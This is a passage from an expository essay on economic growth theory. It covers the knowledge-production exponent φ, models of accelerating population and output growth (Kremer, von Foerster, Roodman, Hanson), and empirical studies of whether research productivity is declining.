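| 0 | 4.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 2.1% | 3.5 | 55 |
| limit | 2.0% | 4 | infinite |

In Jones's model, technology ends up four times as advanced as it otherwise would. Income rises slightly less, because fewer people are left to produce goods. Growth is still noticeably higher after a century, so a government that cares about the next 50 years has good reason to subsidise research under either equation. With a φ of −1, technology would end up only 41% more advanced.

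Some economists therefore defended φ = 1 as a convenient approximation to a value slightly below 1. Groth accepts this in principle but warns that the approximation may fail sooner than people expect. His example is a version of Arrow's model in which knowledge comes from investment. If the true exponent on learning is 0.8, an economist who assumes it is 1 can predict capital per worker that is twice the true level 60 to 70 years after a large increase in an investment subsidy.

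### More researchers, spread over more products

Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others responded in 1998 and 1999 with models that remove the scale effect but let policy change the long-run growth rate. Researchers in these models either invent new products or improve existing ones. In the simple version that Groth presents, the quality of products improves at the rate

g_Q = ξ R/N

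where R is the number of researchers working on improvements, N is the number of products and ξ is a constant. When the population doubles, the number of products eventually doubles too. Each product then has as many researchers as before, and its quality improves at the same rate. Five times as many researchers would be compatible with steady growth if they were working on five times as many products.

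Policy can raise growth permanently in this version by moving researchers from inventing products to improving them. But this requires several parameters to take exact values. Improving a product must get no harder as its quality rises, which is the assumption φ = 1 again, applied to each product separately. Knowledge gained from inventing new products must also not help further research. Groth reports that Chol-Won Li allowed for more general values and found that policy again had no effect on long-run growth. Li later showed that if research can improve k different features of a product, policy affects long-run growth only when at least k + 1 exact conditions hold. These models explain how research could expand without growth speeding up, but they require more exact conditions than Romer's model did.

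### When the population stops growing

If n is zero, long-run growth in Jones's model is also zero. Technology still improves, but more and more slowly. The table starts from growth of 2% a year, with φ at 0.5 and λ at 1, and assumes that the number of researchers changes in proportion to the population.

| | Growth after 100 years | Technology after 100 years | Technology after 200 years | Upper limit |
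|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population grows 1% a year | 2.0% | 7.4 | 55 | none |
| Population constant | 1.0% | 4.0 | 9.0 | none |
| Population shrinks 1% a year | 0.5% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 |

With a constant population, technology still grows without limit, though its growth rate falls towards zero. With a shrinking population, technology approaches a limit of 4 times its present level, compared with 7.4 times in the earlier example with Romer's equation. With φ at −1, the limit would be below 2.3 times the present level.

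Because fertility rates in rich countries are low, Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, considers the possibility that the world's population falls indefinitely instead of levelling off at 8 or 10 billion, as conventionally forecast. Standard growth models then imply that living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. He also finds that if a society waits too long to adopt the best policies, it may be unable to escape this outcome even with the best plan still available.

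None of this has to happen soon. In a 2014 paper with John Fernald, Jones expected the rise of China, India and other emerging economies to keep the world's research workforce growing rapidly for at least several decades. By 2022 he was asking how many talented researchers the world had missed because of poverty in China and India and barriers to women inventors. He also mentioned the more distant possibility that artificial intelligence might replace people as researchers, in which case research could keep expanding even if the population did not.

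## The long historical record of accelerating growth

Jones's tests go back only to 1880, but growth in world population and output sped up enormously over thousands of years. This longer record is the best evidence that technical progress can lead to faster technical progress.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who were electrical engineers, fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, writes it as

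dN/dt = a N^(1+k)

where N is population and a and k are constants. The best-fitting k was very close to 1. This is the explosive case r = 2, in which the growth rate is proportional to population itself. The fitted curve is roughly 180 billion people divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so population doubles each time the remaining time halves. On Friday 13 November 2026 it becomes infinite.

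Von Foerster did not believe his doomsday prediction for 2026, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, and used the date to get attention. His population curve did surprisingly well at first. In 1994, halfway to the date, Willms found population above its projection. But by 2016 the curve had reached 18 billion, when the world had only about 7.5 billion people.

### Kremer's model

The engineers did not base their equation on an economic model. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) derived it from two older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until it reaches the limit set by land and technology. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

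If the amount of land is fixed at 1, output is Y = A N^α, and income per person is A/N^(1−α). More people on the same land means less for each. Population rises when income is above some level ȳ and falls when it is below. Kremer first assumes that this happens instantly, which gives

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The exponent 1 − α is land's share of income, and Kremer considered one third a generous estimate. With that value, doubling the level of technology lets the land support eight times as many people at the same income.

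Now suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = gN

where g is research productivity per person. This is Romer's 1990 equation with the whole population as researchers. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

(dN/dt)/N = bN, where b = g/(1−α)

The singularity is easiest to see from 1/N, which changes at a rate of −(dN/dt)/N² = −b and so falls by the same amount every year. It starts at 1/N₀, where N₀ is the initial population, and reaches zero after 1/(bN₀) years, when N is infinite. Kremer mentions this in a footnote and adds that falling birth rates would prevent it.

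Romer's model with a steadily growing workforce had no singularity, but here better technology also makes the workforce grow faster.

The result does not require φ to equal 1. With Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ N^λ A^φ, population growth is proportional to N raised to the power

λ − (1−α)(1−φ)

and population becomes infinite in finite time whenever this power is positive. If λ is 1 and land's share is one third, any φ above −2 is enough. Ideas can become much harder to find and growth will still explode, provided that each advance leads to enough additional people.

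### A million years of population data

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.52 percentage points higher per year (standard error 0.03). The intercept was practically zero, as the model predicts, and population explained 92% of the variation in growth. The last column of the table multiplies population by the 0.52-point slope.

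| Period starting | Population, millions | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

Starting from the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990, Kremer's slope implies an infinite population after 36 years, again in 2026. Kremer did not use the slope to make a forecast.

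Giving more weight to longer periods reduced the share of variation explained to 62% but hardly changed the slope. Three other population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated the exponent on N instead of fixing it at 1, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43. The relationship was weaker in some samples that end in the Middle Ages, which he attributed to the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

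Many things besides population could explain a rising trend, so Kremer also compared regions. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If the regions began with similar technology and populations proportional to their land area, the larger ones should have invented more.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
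|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The Old World had the most advanced technology in 1500. In the Americas, the Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Kremer reports that the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The five regions rank in the same order by technology as by size, and the chance of this would be 1 in 120 if size made no difference.

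However, a larger landmass also has more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking of regions. The model also fits the magnitudes less well than the ranking. To match the Old World's population density, Kremer needed a value of b about six times the one from his regressions, and the model then predicted only about a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas. The comparison supports some link between population and invention, but gives little support to the exact equation.

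### Why the pattern broke

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Kremer's fuller model, in which population takes time to respond, includes such a decline. While technology improves slowly, births keep up with it and income stays near ȳ. As progress speeds up, population falls behind and income per person starts to rise. At first, higher income makes population grow even faster. Above a certain level, it slows population growth, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, and partly because they pay for more education. After this shift to smaller families, known as the demographic transition, new ideas still make people richer but no longer add to the number of future inventors.

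The same research equation can then produce both the ancient acceleration and steady modern growth. Kremer looked for values of λ and φ that fit both the historical relationship between population and its growth rate and modern TFP growth of 2% with population growth of 1%. He found λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. When technology determines population, the power on N is 1.2 − 0.6/3, or 1, and growth leads to a singularity. When population instead grows at its own rate n, Jones's formula λn/(1−φ) gives long-run growth of 2n, or 2% a year if n is 1%. The exact values are doubtful because they treat recent growth as the long-run rate, and Jones later argued that recent growth was well above that rate. But the explanation does not depend on the exact values. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, likewise uses endogenous growth theory and the demographic transition to explain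 both trends.

In 2000 Oded Galor and David Weil published a model in which families choose between having more children and educating them better. Technical progress depends on the population's size and education. For most of history, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, so parents spend extra income on larger families and growth accelerates much as in Kremer's model. Eventually technology changes so quickly that education becomes worthwhile, and parents have fewer children and educate them more. After that, the rate of progress levels off if the population does, but it can keep rising if the population keeps growing. The model makes no firm prediction about which will happen.

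*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (Jones 1999, published 2001) also keeps the feedback from people to ideas. In its model, technology and population increase for thousands of years while living standards hardly rise, and then living standards rise dramatically. Jones also gives a large role to institutions that let inventors profit from their work. He sets φ at about 0.5, so once births stop responding to income, growth depends on population growth, as in his 1995 model.

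Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott (2002) explained the change without any such feedback. Their economy can produce goods by a method that needs land or by one that does not, and the technology for each improves at its own constant rate. At first only the method that needs land is worth using, and population growth absorbs the gains. If its technology improves by 0.1% a year and land's share of income is one third, population grows by roughly 0.3% a year and income per person does not grow. Once the other method becomes productive enough, capital and labour move into it. The fixed supply of land then no longer holds back output per worker, and the economy behaves like Solow's, with steadily rising income per person. Growth speeds up only once, during the switch, because the model has no third method to switch to.

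The timing of the acceleration could help distinguish between these explanations. Hansen and Prescott's model implies that population growth was roughly constant until shortly before the Industrial Revolution, while Kremer's implies that it had been rising for thousands of years before that.

### Roodman's projection

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, asked what the long record would imply if its pattern continued. He used gross world product, the total output of all countries, from 10,000 BC to 2019, and the equation

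growth rate of Y = s Y^B + δ + random shocks

where s, B and δ are constants. B corresponds to r − 1 in the earlier equation for technology. The shocks have lasting effects. In one simulated history a plague might delay an important invention by centuries, along with everything that would have followed from it.

Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is about half of Kremer's value for population, but any positive B is enough for a singularity. Most of the actual figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Starting from 2019 output, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability of it never happening was about 1 in 10^69.

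That probability holds only if the equation is right, and the model predicted badly when Roodman fitted it only to data from before each date he tested. It greatly underestimated output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has overestimated it since 1990. Close to a singularity, the growth rate in this equation is about 1/(B × years remaining). In 2020, with 27 years left, world output should have been growing by almost 7% a year. It had doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

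The projected date of the singularity has also moved later. When Roodman used data only through 2000, the median projection was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data postponed it by 16 years. We would expect such a delay if the acceleration had already ended.

For population alone, the median explosion date is 2175. Roodman attributes the delay to the worldwide fall in fertility, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The equation fits income per person poorly, with the typical simulated path exploding before 6600 BC. Until about 1800, growth in world output came mostly from population growth.

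Even a good fit would not establish a singularity. Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer adapted, uses an equation of the same form as Ord's example of growth that accelerates forever without a singularity. The alternative Roodman tested and rejected was constant exponential growth. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests, and does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that production uses up, one simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

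### How good are the early data?

Most of the early figures are guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas Kremer and Roodman both used, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

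The compilers of the different series borrowed from each other, so agreement between the series is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Angus Maddison's estimates before 1500 draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out. Roodman used Maddison's incomes where they existed, assumed $400 per person in 10,000 BC, and filled the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise with population. His output figures for the ancient world therefore derive largely from population estimates.

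Kremer argued that growth was already speeding up before industrialisation, because population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. This conclusion depends on his estimate of 170 million people in AD 1. His appendix lists two other estimates for that year, 133 million and 300 million. With 300 million, the rates become 0.043% and 0.037%, which would mean that growth slowed.

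Kremer replied to part of this criticism by arguing that random errors should hide the relationship more often than create it, since underestimating a population makes the growth that follows look too fast. He also thought that McEvedy and Jones believed in bursts of growth after major inventions, followed by stagnation, so they were unlikely to have built his theory into their guesses. These arguments answer the charge of bias, but the data are still too imprecise to show a trend. When Garfinkel estimated the power on population from Kremer's figures up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero would mean exponential growth, so these figures cannot rule it out.

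### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

In 2000 Robin Hanson instead modelled world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate. The sum's growth rate is the average of these rates, weighted by each part's share of output. It rises when a fast-growing part, such as farming or industry, becomes large enough to affect the average, then levels off until an even faster-growing part does the same.

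Garfinkel thinks the rise of modern growth may have been a single transition of this sort. Foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farmers raised output by clearing land and breeding better crops and animals, while industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research. He sees no strong reason why one equation with fixed parameters should describe all three kinds of economy.

In the discussion of the essay, Paul Christiano objected that a model with several separate growth rates should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters to adjust. He added that the data since 1500 are fairly good and that the model fits them badly, because growth rose gradually in that period. Garfinkel replied that a transition can easily take centuries to spread around the world, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas boosted the Old World's population in a way that had little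 to do with any long trend. Garfinkel considers the two accounts about equally plausible.

Roodman's test somewhat supports the idea of jumps. If growth had accelerated smoothly apart from random shocks, three large underestimates in a row, in 1820, 1870 and 1913, would be very unlikely. Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that these may all be over. But he pointed out that Hanson's version does not predict stability. Hanson used the sizes of the earlier jumps to suggest that the next one could bring a doubling time of days or weeks, and concluded that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century". With so few past jumps, estimates of when another will come, or how large it will be, are little more than guesses.

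The long record makes it likely that larger populations once produced more ideas, which in turn supported still larger populations, although the early data are too poor to show how strong this feedback was. The record cannot show whether the feedback will return, because in every period when it operated, additional output led to more births. Richer societies now have fewer children, so something else would have to turn output into research, perhaps AI that can do the work of researchers. The effect on growth would then depend on how quickly new ideas are becoming harder to find today, which cannot be estimated from ancient population figures.

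## Evidence since 1998 on whether ideas get harder to find

By the late 1990s economists had two explanations for why growth had stayed steady while the number of researchers multiplied. Either φ is below 1, as Jones argued, or φ is 1 for any single product but a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products.

### Spreading research over more products

Young (1998), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, argues that a larger economy can do more research without growing faster, because the research is spread over more products. With contraceptives, for example, a larger market makes it worthwhile to develop more kinds, and users gain from the choice, but each kind then needs its own research to keep improving. Young adds that growth might even slow, because greater variety can reduce the return to improving any one product.

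Jones compared this model with similar ones by Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson by writing them all in one framework. Let L be the workforce, s the share of it doing research, and B the number of products, with

B = L^κ

Each product then has sL/B researchers. If Romer's equation with φ = 1 holds for each product separately, the quality of every product grows at

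g = δ s L^(1−κ)

When κ is exactly 1, L drops out and the growth rate is δs. Income per person also rises as the variety of products grows, and that part of the increase depends on population growth.

If κ is below 1, the number of products rises more slowly than the workforce, so research per product keeps increasing and growth becomes explosive again. If κ is above 1, research per product falls and quality eventually stops growing. Jones called the need for both κ = 1 and φ = 1 a "double knife-edge".

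Over a century, though, a small error in κ makes little difference. Suppose quality initially grows 2% a year and the workforce grows 1% a year. After 100 years, quality grows 2.2% a year if κ is 0.9 and 1.8% if κ is 1.1.

### How finding ideas could become harder

Jones's equation allows for ideas becoming harder to find but does not explain why they would. Samuel Kortum offered an explanation in 1997 by treating research as a series of random draws. Each draw is a new technique, and firms adopt it only if it beats the best one they have. Suppose the productivity of techniques follows a Pareto distribution, meaning that the share with productivity above x is x^(−a). The best of M draws then has a productivity of roughly M^(1/a). If a is 3, finding a technique twice as good takes eight times as many draws.

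Let R researchers make one draw each per year, so that dM/dt = R. Since A = M^(1/a),

dA/dt = (1/a) R A^(1−a)

This is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − a. If a is 3, φ is −2, and a research workforce growing at 1% a year produces long-run growth of a third of a per cent a year.

Kortum's model also accounts for the puzzling fall in patents per researcher. After M draws, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1/M. If research grows at a steady rate, M eventually grows at the same rate, so the number of successful draws per year stays constant while the number of researchers rises. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) note in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that this decline in patents per researcher motivated the early models of this kind.

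In 1998 Paul Segerstrom kept Aghion and Howitt's assumption that quality improvements are of a fixed size, but assumed that each improvement to a product makes the next one harder. If every improvement raises quality by 5% and the research needed for the next one by 10%, quality can grow only about half as fast as research effort. With population growth of 1%, long-run growth is about 0.5%, as in Jones's model with φ at −1.

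Kortum argued that steady growth required a Pareto distribution, in which extremely good techniques are relatively common. With an exponential distribution, where they are much rarer, the best of M draws rises only with log M. Exponential growth in research then adds the same absolute amount to productivity each year, so the growth rate falls towards zero. In a 2023 paper, Jones showed that growth can continue even with an exponential distribution if new ideas are combinations of old ones. N ingredients have 2^N possible combinations, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so the best combination improves in proportion to N.

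### Ha and Howitt's comparison

If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers, but if research spreads over more products, it requires only that research remain a constant share of the economy. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested both predictions on American data for the second half of the twentieth century. They also counted researchers in the G5, a group of five large rich countries including the United States.

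| | Average | Trend per year, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, US | 1.40% | −0.01 |
| Growth in researchers, G5 | 4.73% | −0.14 |
| Growth in researchers, US | 4.20% | −0.13 |
| Research spending as a share of GDP, US | 2.43% | +0.01 |

The number of researchers kept rising, but its growth rate fell by more than two thirds. Jones's model implies that productivity growth should eventually decline when the growth rate of research falls. Productivity growth instead had no significant trend, falling until about 1975 and then recovering. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP every year from 1957 to 2000, as the product-spreading models require.

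A slow response could explain why no decline appeared. In Jones's model with φ at −2 and growth near 1.4%, growth takes about 16 years to close half the gap to a new long-run rate, so a decline should have been visible within half a century. With φ at 0.5, closing half the gap takes about a century, but the rapid increase in researchers should then have made growth rise sharply, and it did not. Ha and Howitt concede that the whole period may have been a transition, but reply that a theory with such long delays has little relevance for policy.

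They next tested whether pairs of variables move together in the long run, which statisticians call cointegration. If φ is below 1 and productivity growth is steady, the logarithms of productivity and of research effort should keep a stable relationship. They found no such relationship with any of three measures of research, but seven ratios of research to the size of the economy all tended to return to a stable level. Those stable ratios do not favour either side, because Jones's model also implies a constant research share in the long run. And failing to detect a relationship in about 50 yearly observations is weak evidence that none exists, as Ha and Howitt acknowledge.

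The forecasts are more persuasive. Ha and Howitt fitted each model to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then used it to predict productivity up to 2000, given the research that actually took place. They did this in three ways for each cut-off date, making 12 comparisons. The average error was about 4.4% for the product-spreading model and 8.5% for Jones's model, which did worse in 11 of the 12 because it kept predicting a slowdown. Over the full period, however, Jones's model fitted slightly better, and a straight-line trend that ignored research fitted almost as well as either model.

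The comparison also ends during the computer boom of the late 1990s, which favors the product-spreading model. As reported earlier, US output per worker grew 1.7% a year from 1987 to 2007 and 1.1% a year over the next decade. The slowdown in Jones's model came later than the model had predicted, and the financial crisis may be partly responsible for it.

Another weakness is that Ha and Howitt's comparison of trends depends on counting military and space research, which made up over half the American total in some years and grew very fast around 1960. Without it, growth in the number of researchers has no significant downward trend, while research spending rises as a share of GDP. Those trends support Jones, although the forecasts still favour the product-spreading model by about two to one. Ha and Howitt reasonably prefer to include military research because so much of modern computing and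 aviation came out of it.

They cite other studies in support. Marios Zachariadis found that productivity in American industries grew faster where research was a larger share of output. Hulya Ulku estimated the exponent on existing knowledge at almost exactly 1, using data from 41 countries between 1981 and 1997.

Comparisons between rich and emerging economies give more mixed results. In 19 OECD countries from the 1960s to 2016, neither the number of researchers nor capital spending on research had a significant effect on the growth rate. In 26 emerging economies from 1988 to 2016, both had positive effects, but only the effect of capital spending remains significant when China and India are excluded. These results fit a φ below 1. Bond-Smith (2021) explains in *The unintended consequences of increasing returns to scale in geographical economics* that diminishing returns to ideas remove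 the scale effect only in the long run, so an economy that is still building up its research sector should grow faster for a time. But emerging economies also grow by copying foreign technology, and growth can itself increase research because governments can afford more laboratories when their economies are booming.

### Research productivity inside single products

Economists cannot easily separate the two explanations using data for a whole economy, because nobody has a reliable count of products. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore also examines individual products and industries. If research has only spread across more products, the same amount of research on one product should raise its quality as fast as it used to.

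They define research productivity as the growth rate that each researcher produces:

research productivity = (growth rate of A) / (number of researchers)

In Romer's 1990 equation this ratio is the constant δ. In Jones's equation with λ = 1 it is δA^(φ−1), which falls as technology advances if φ is below 1. The two rates of change therefore give an estimate of φ:

1 − φ = (yearly fall in research productivity) / (growth rate of A)

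Bloom and colleagues measure the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This "effective" number of researchers also counts spending on equipment, as the number of graduates the same money would have hired.

Computer chips are the clearest case. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. That rate held for decades, but by 2014 sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8.

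The table shows some of the paper's other results.

| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | −2.1 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.8 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | −1.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | −6.2 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | – |
| Sales of listed firms | since about 1980 | 11.1% | −0.1 |

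The figure for corn counts only research on better seed. If research on protecting crops is included, the fall is 6.2% a year. Soybeans and wheat show similar declines, but for cotton the broader measure gives a slight rise in research productivity. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by years of life saved. For heart disease, research productivity fell by 3.7% a year when they measured research by the number of publications and by 7.2% when they used the number of clinical trials.

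Research effort across the whole economy has increased 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 14 years.

These cases are a serious problem for the product-spreading models, which need φ to be 1 within each product. They do not show what happens in the economy as a whole, because new products may appear just as old ones run out of easy improvements. Corn and chips are both mature technologies, and research productivity might be much higher in a new field. The whole-economy estimate includes new fields, but it also reflects any spreading of research over more products. The case against φ = 1 is strong because research productivity declines in both kinds of data.

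The implied values of φ range from −6.2 to 0.8, but part of that spread comes from the units. If we measured progress in chips by the square root of the number of transistors, it would grow at 17.5% instead of 35%, and the same fall in research productivity would imply a φ of 0.6 instead of 0.8. No single φ describes how hard research is in every field. Units also affect whole-economy estimates, because A, the term that multiplies labour in the production function, grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP. An estimate of −2 based on TFP becomes −1 if we use A.

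Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The objection is strong for chips. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher in 2014 was adding over 150,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971. Chip ideas became harder to find only in percentage terms. For the whole economy, however, TFP has risen only three- or fourfold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher has still fallen at least tenfold.

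### Whether the added researchers are less able

A sixfold increase in researchers may have brought in people with less talent for research. If so, research productivity would fall even if ideas were as easy to find as before, and the fall would stop once the share of people in research stopped rising. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*.

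They first argue that Bloom and colleagues mismeasure research by dividing spending by average pay. Suppose the number of researchers rises from 100 to 600 and their average ability halves. If pay per unit of ability stays the same, average pay also halves and total spending triples. Dividing spending by average pay gives a sixfold increase in research, although effective research has only tripled. The correct divisor would be the price of a fixed amount of ability, which nobody can observe directly.

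Ekerdt and Wu used US surveys and census data to count scientists and engineers whose main work is research. Their number rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Without correcting for ability, this implies a φ of −0.8. Ekerdt and Wu then estimated a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to become researchers, partly based on their talents.

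The estimate relies on two facts about earnings. People who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are weaker than average. Earnings also became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates as the share of workers with a degree rose from 10% to 37%. In the model, inequality rises because the additional students are less able than those who would have gone to college anyway. Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the average ability of researchers fell by 49%, almost entirely because college education expanded.

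Correcting for this raises the predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85. Since that rate is proportional to 1/(1 − φ), the correction raises a φ of −0.8 to roughly zero. With population growth of 1% a year, predicted long-run growth rises from about 0.6% to 1% a year. Ideas still get harder to find in percentage terms, but much more slowly.

The size of the correction depends on how much of the rise in earnings inequality reflects ability. Graduates' pay could also have become more unequal because new technology raised the wages of some specialists, or because top salaries rose for other reasons. The model would attribute some of that inequality to weaker students and so overstate the fall in ability. It also assumes that the distribution of talent in the population and people's access to careers did not change in ways that would raise average ability. But Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik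 Hurst, Jones and Peter Klenow report that white men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. Research careers probably opened up too, which would have brought in talented people whom employers had kept out.

More direct evidence does point to some decline. In a supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare test scores from two American surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more widely spread scores, while other workers' scores showed no such change. They also compare inventors whose patents date from the same year but who started patenting at different times. Inventors who started in the 1990s received about 13% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, compared with 30% fewer for those who started in the 2000s and 43% fewer for the 2010s.

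Comparing patents from the same year removes any increase in difficulty that affects all inventors equally. But inventors who started later had less experience in that year, and Ekerdt and Wu cannot fully separate experience from ability. Newcomers may also have more to learn before they reach the frontier of their field, in which case their lower output would be a sign that ideas are getting harder to find.

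Researchers also need equipment. Fort and colleagues mention recent work by Growiec and co-authors and by Ekerdt in which research labour and research capital are complements, so a shortage of capital makes each researcher less productive. If that is right, economists whose equations count only people will mistake some of the effect of inadequate equipment for a low φ.

### Patents have not become harder to get

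Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues separately examined the link between research and patents and the link between patents and growth. They matched patents to confidential census records for all private US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the familiar pattern, in which research spending tripled but sales per worker grew no faster.

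Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research nevertheless rose. The increase in patents that a firm got from doubling its research spending also grew, from about 20% in the late 1970s to about 40% by the 2010s. Results were similar when based on citations or on breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. After accounting for research spending, Fort and colleagues found a significant long-term decline in patenting in only two of 18 specifications.

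Earlier studies may have reached a different conclusion because they covered firms that produced a shrinking share of patents. Bloom and colleagues drew their firm-level evidence from listed companies and manufacturers. Fort and colleagues also found that patents per research dollar had fallen among listed companies, but those companies' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, as software, management and professional services gained share.

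Whether rising patents per dollar contradict a φ below 1 depends on what a patent represents. If each patent is one more design, as in Romer's 1990 model, patents per researcher equal δA^φ, which rises with A whenever φ is positive. The result is then compatible with any φ between 0 and 1. If each patent is a fixed percentage improvement, as in Segerstrom's model, patents per researcher should fall whenever φ is below 1, and the result would contradict Jones. Nobody knows how large an improvement the typical patent represents, or whether that size has been constant.

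Firms may also have become more willing to patent small advances, or the patent office more willing to accept them. If so, a given increase in patents should come with less growth than before. Fort and colleagues found that firms with faster growth in patents had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this relationship did not weaken over four decades. This finding is a correlation, so it does not show how much of the growth the patents caused.

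The part of firms' growth that their own patents did not explain declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests instead that ideas "might just be harder to sell". These explanations have different implications for φ. If markets reward good ideas less, better competition or regulation might restore growth without any change in φ. But a loss of spillovers between firms would reduce research productivity across the economy, even if each firm's own research were as productive as before.

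### The values of φ that remain plausible

Ekerdt and Wu list several earlier estimates for the whole economy. Fernald and Jones used −1.63 in 2014. Jones's 2002 paper considered values of −2.03, −4 and −19. At the other extreme, Michael Peters obtained 0.88 by studying the settlement of expelled Germans after the Second World War, which changed regional populations for reasons unrelated to local technology. The next table compares the main estimates. The last column applies Jones's formula with λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year.

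| Estimate | φ | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Peters | 0.88 | 8.3% |
| Ekerdt and Wu, corrected for ability | about 0 | 1.0% |
| Ekerdt and Wu, number of researchers only | −0.8 | 0.6% |
| Fernald and Jones | −1.6 | 0.4% |
| Bloom and colleagues | −2.1 | 0.3% |
| Ha and Howitt, best fit for Jones's model | −4.9 | 0.2% |

Peters's value of 0.88 for φ is hard to accept for a whole country, because it implies that the expansion of research since the 1930s should have raised growth far above anything on record. Part of what he measured may be the advantage of a larger local market rather than the effect of past ideas on new ones.

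The other estimates depend on λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated work, and most of them use a value of 1. With λ at 0.5, Bloom and colleagues' data give a φ of about −0.8 instead of −2.1, and Ekerdt and Wu's corrected estimate rises from zero to about 0.5.

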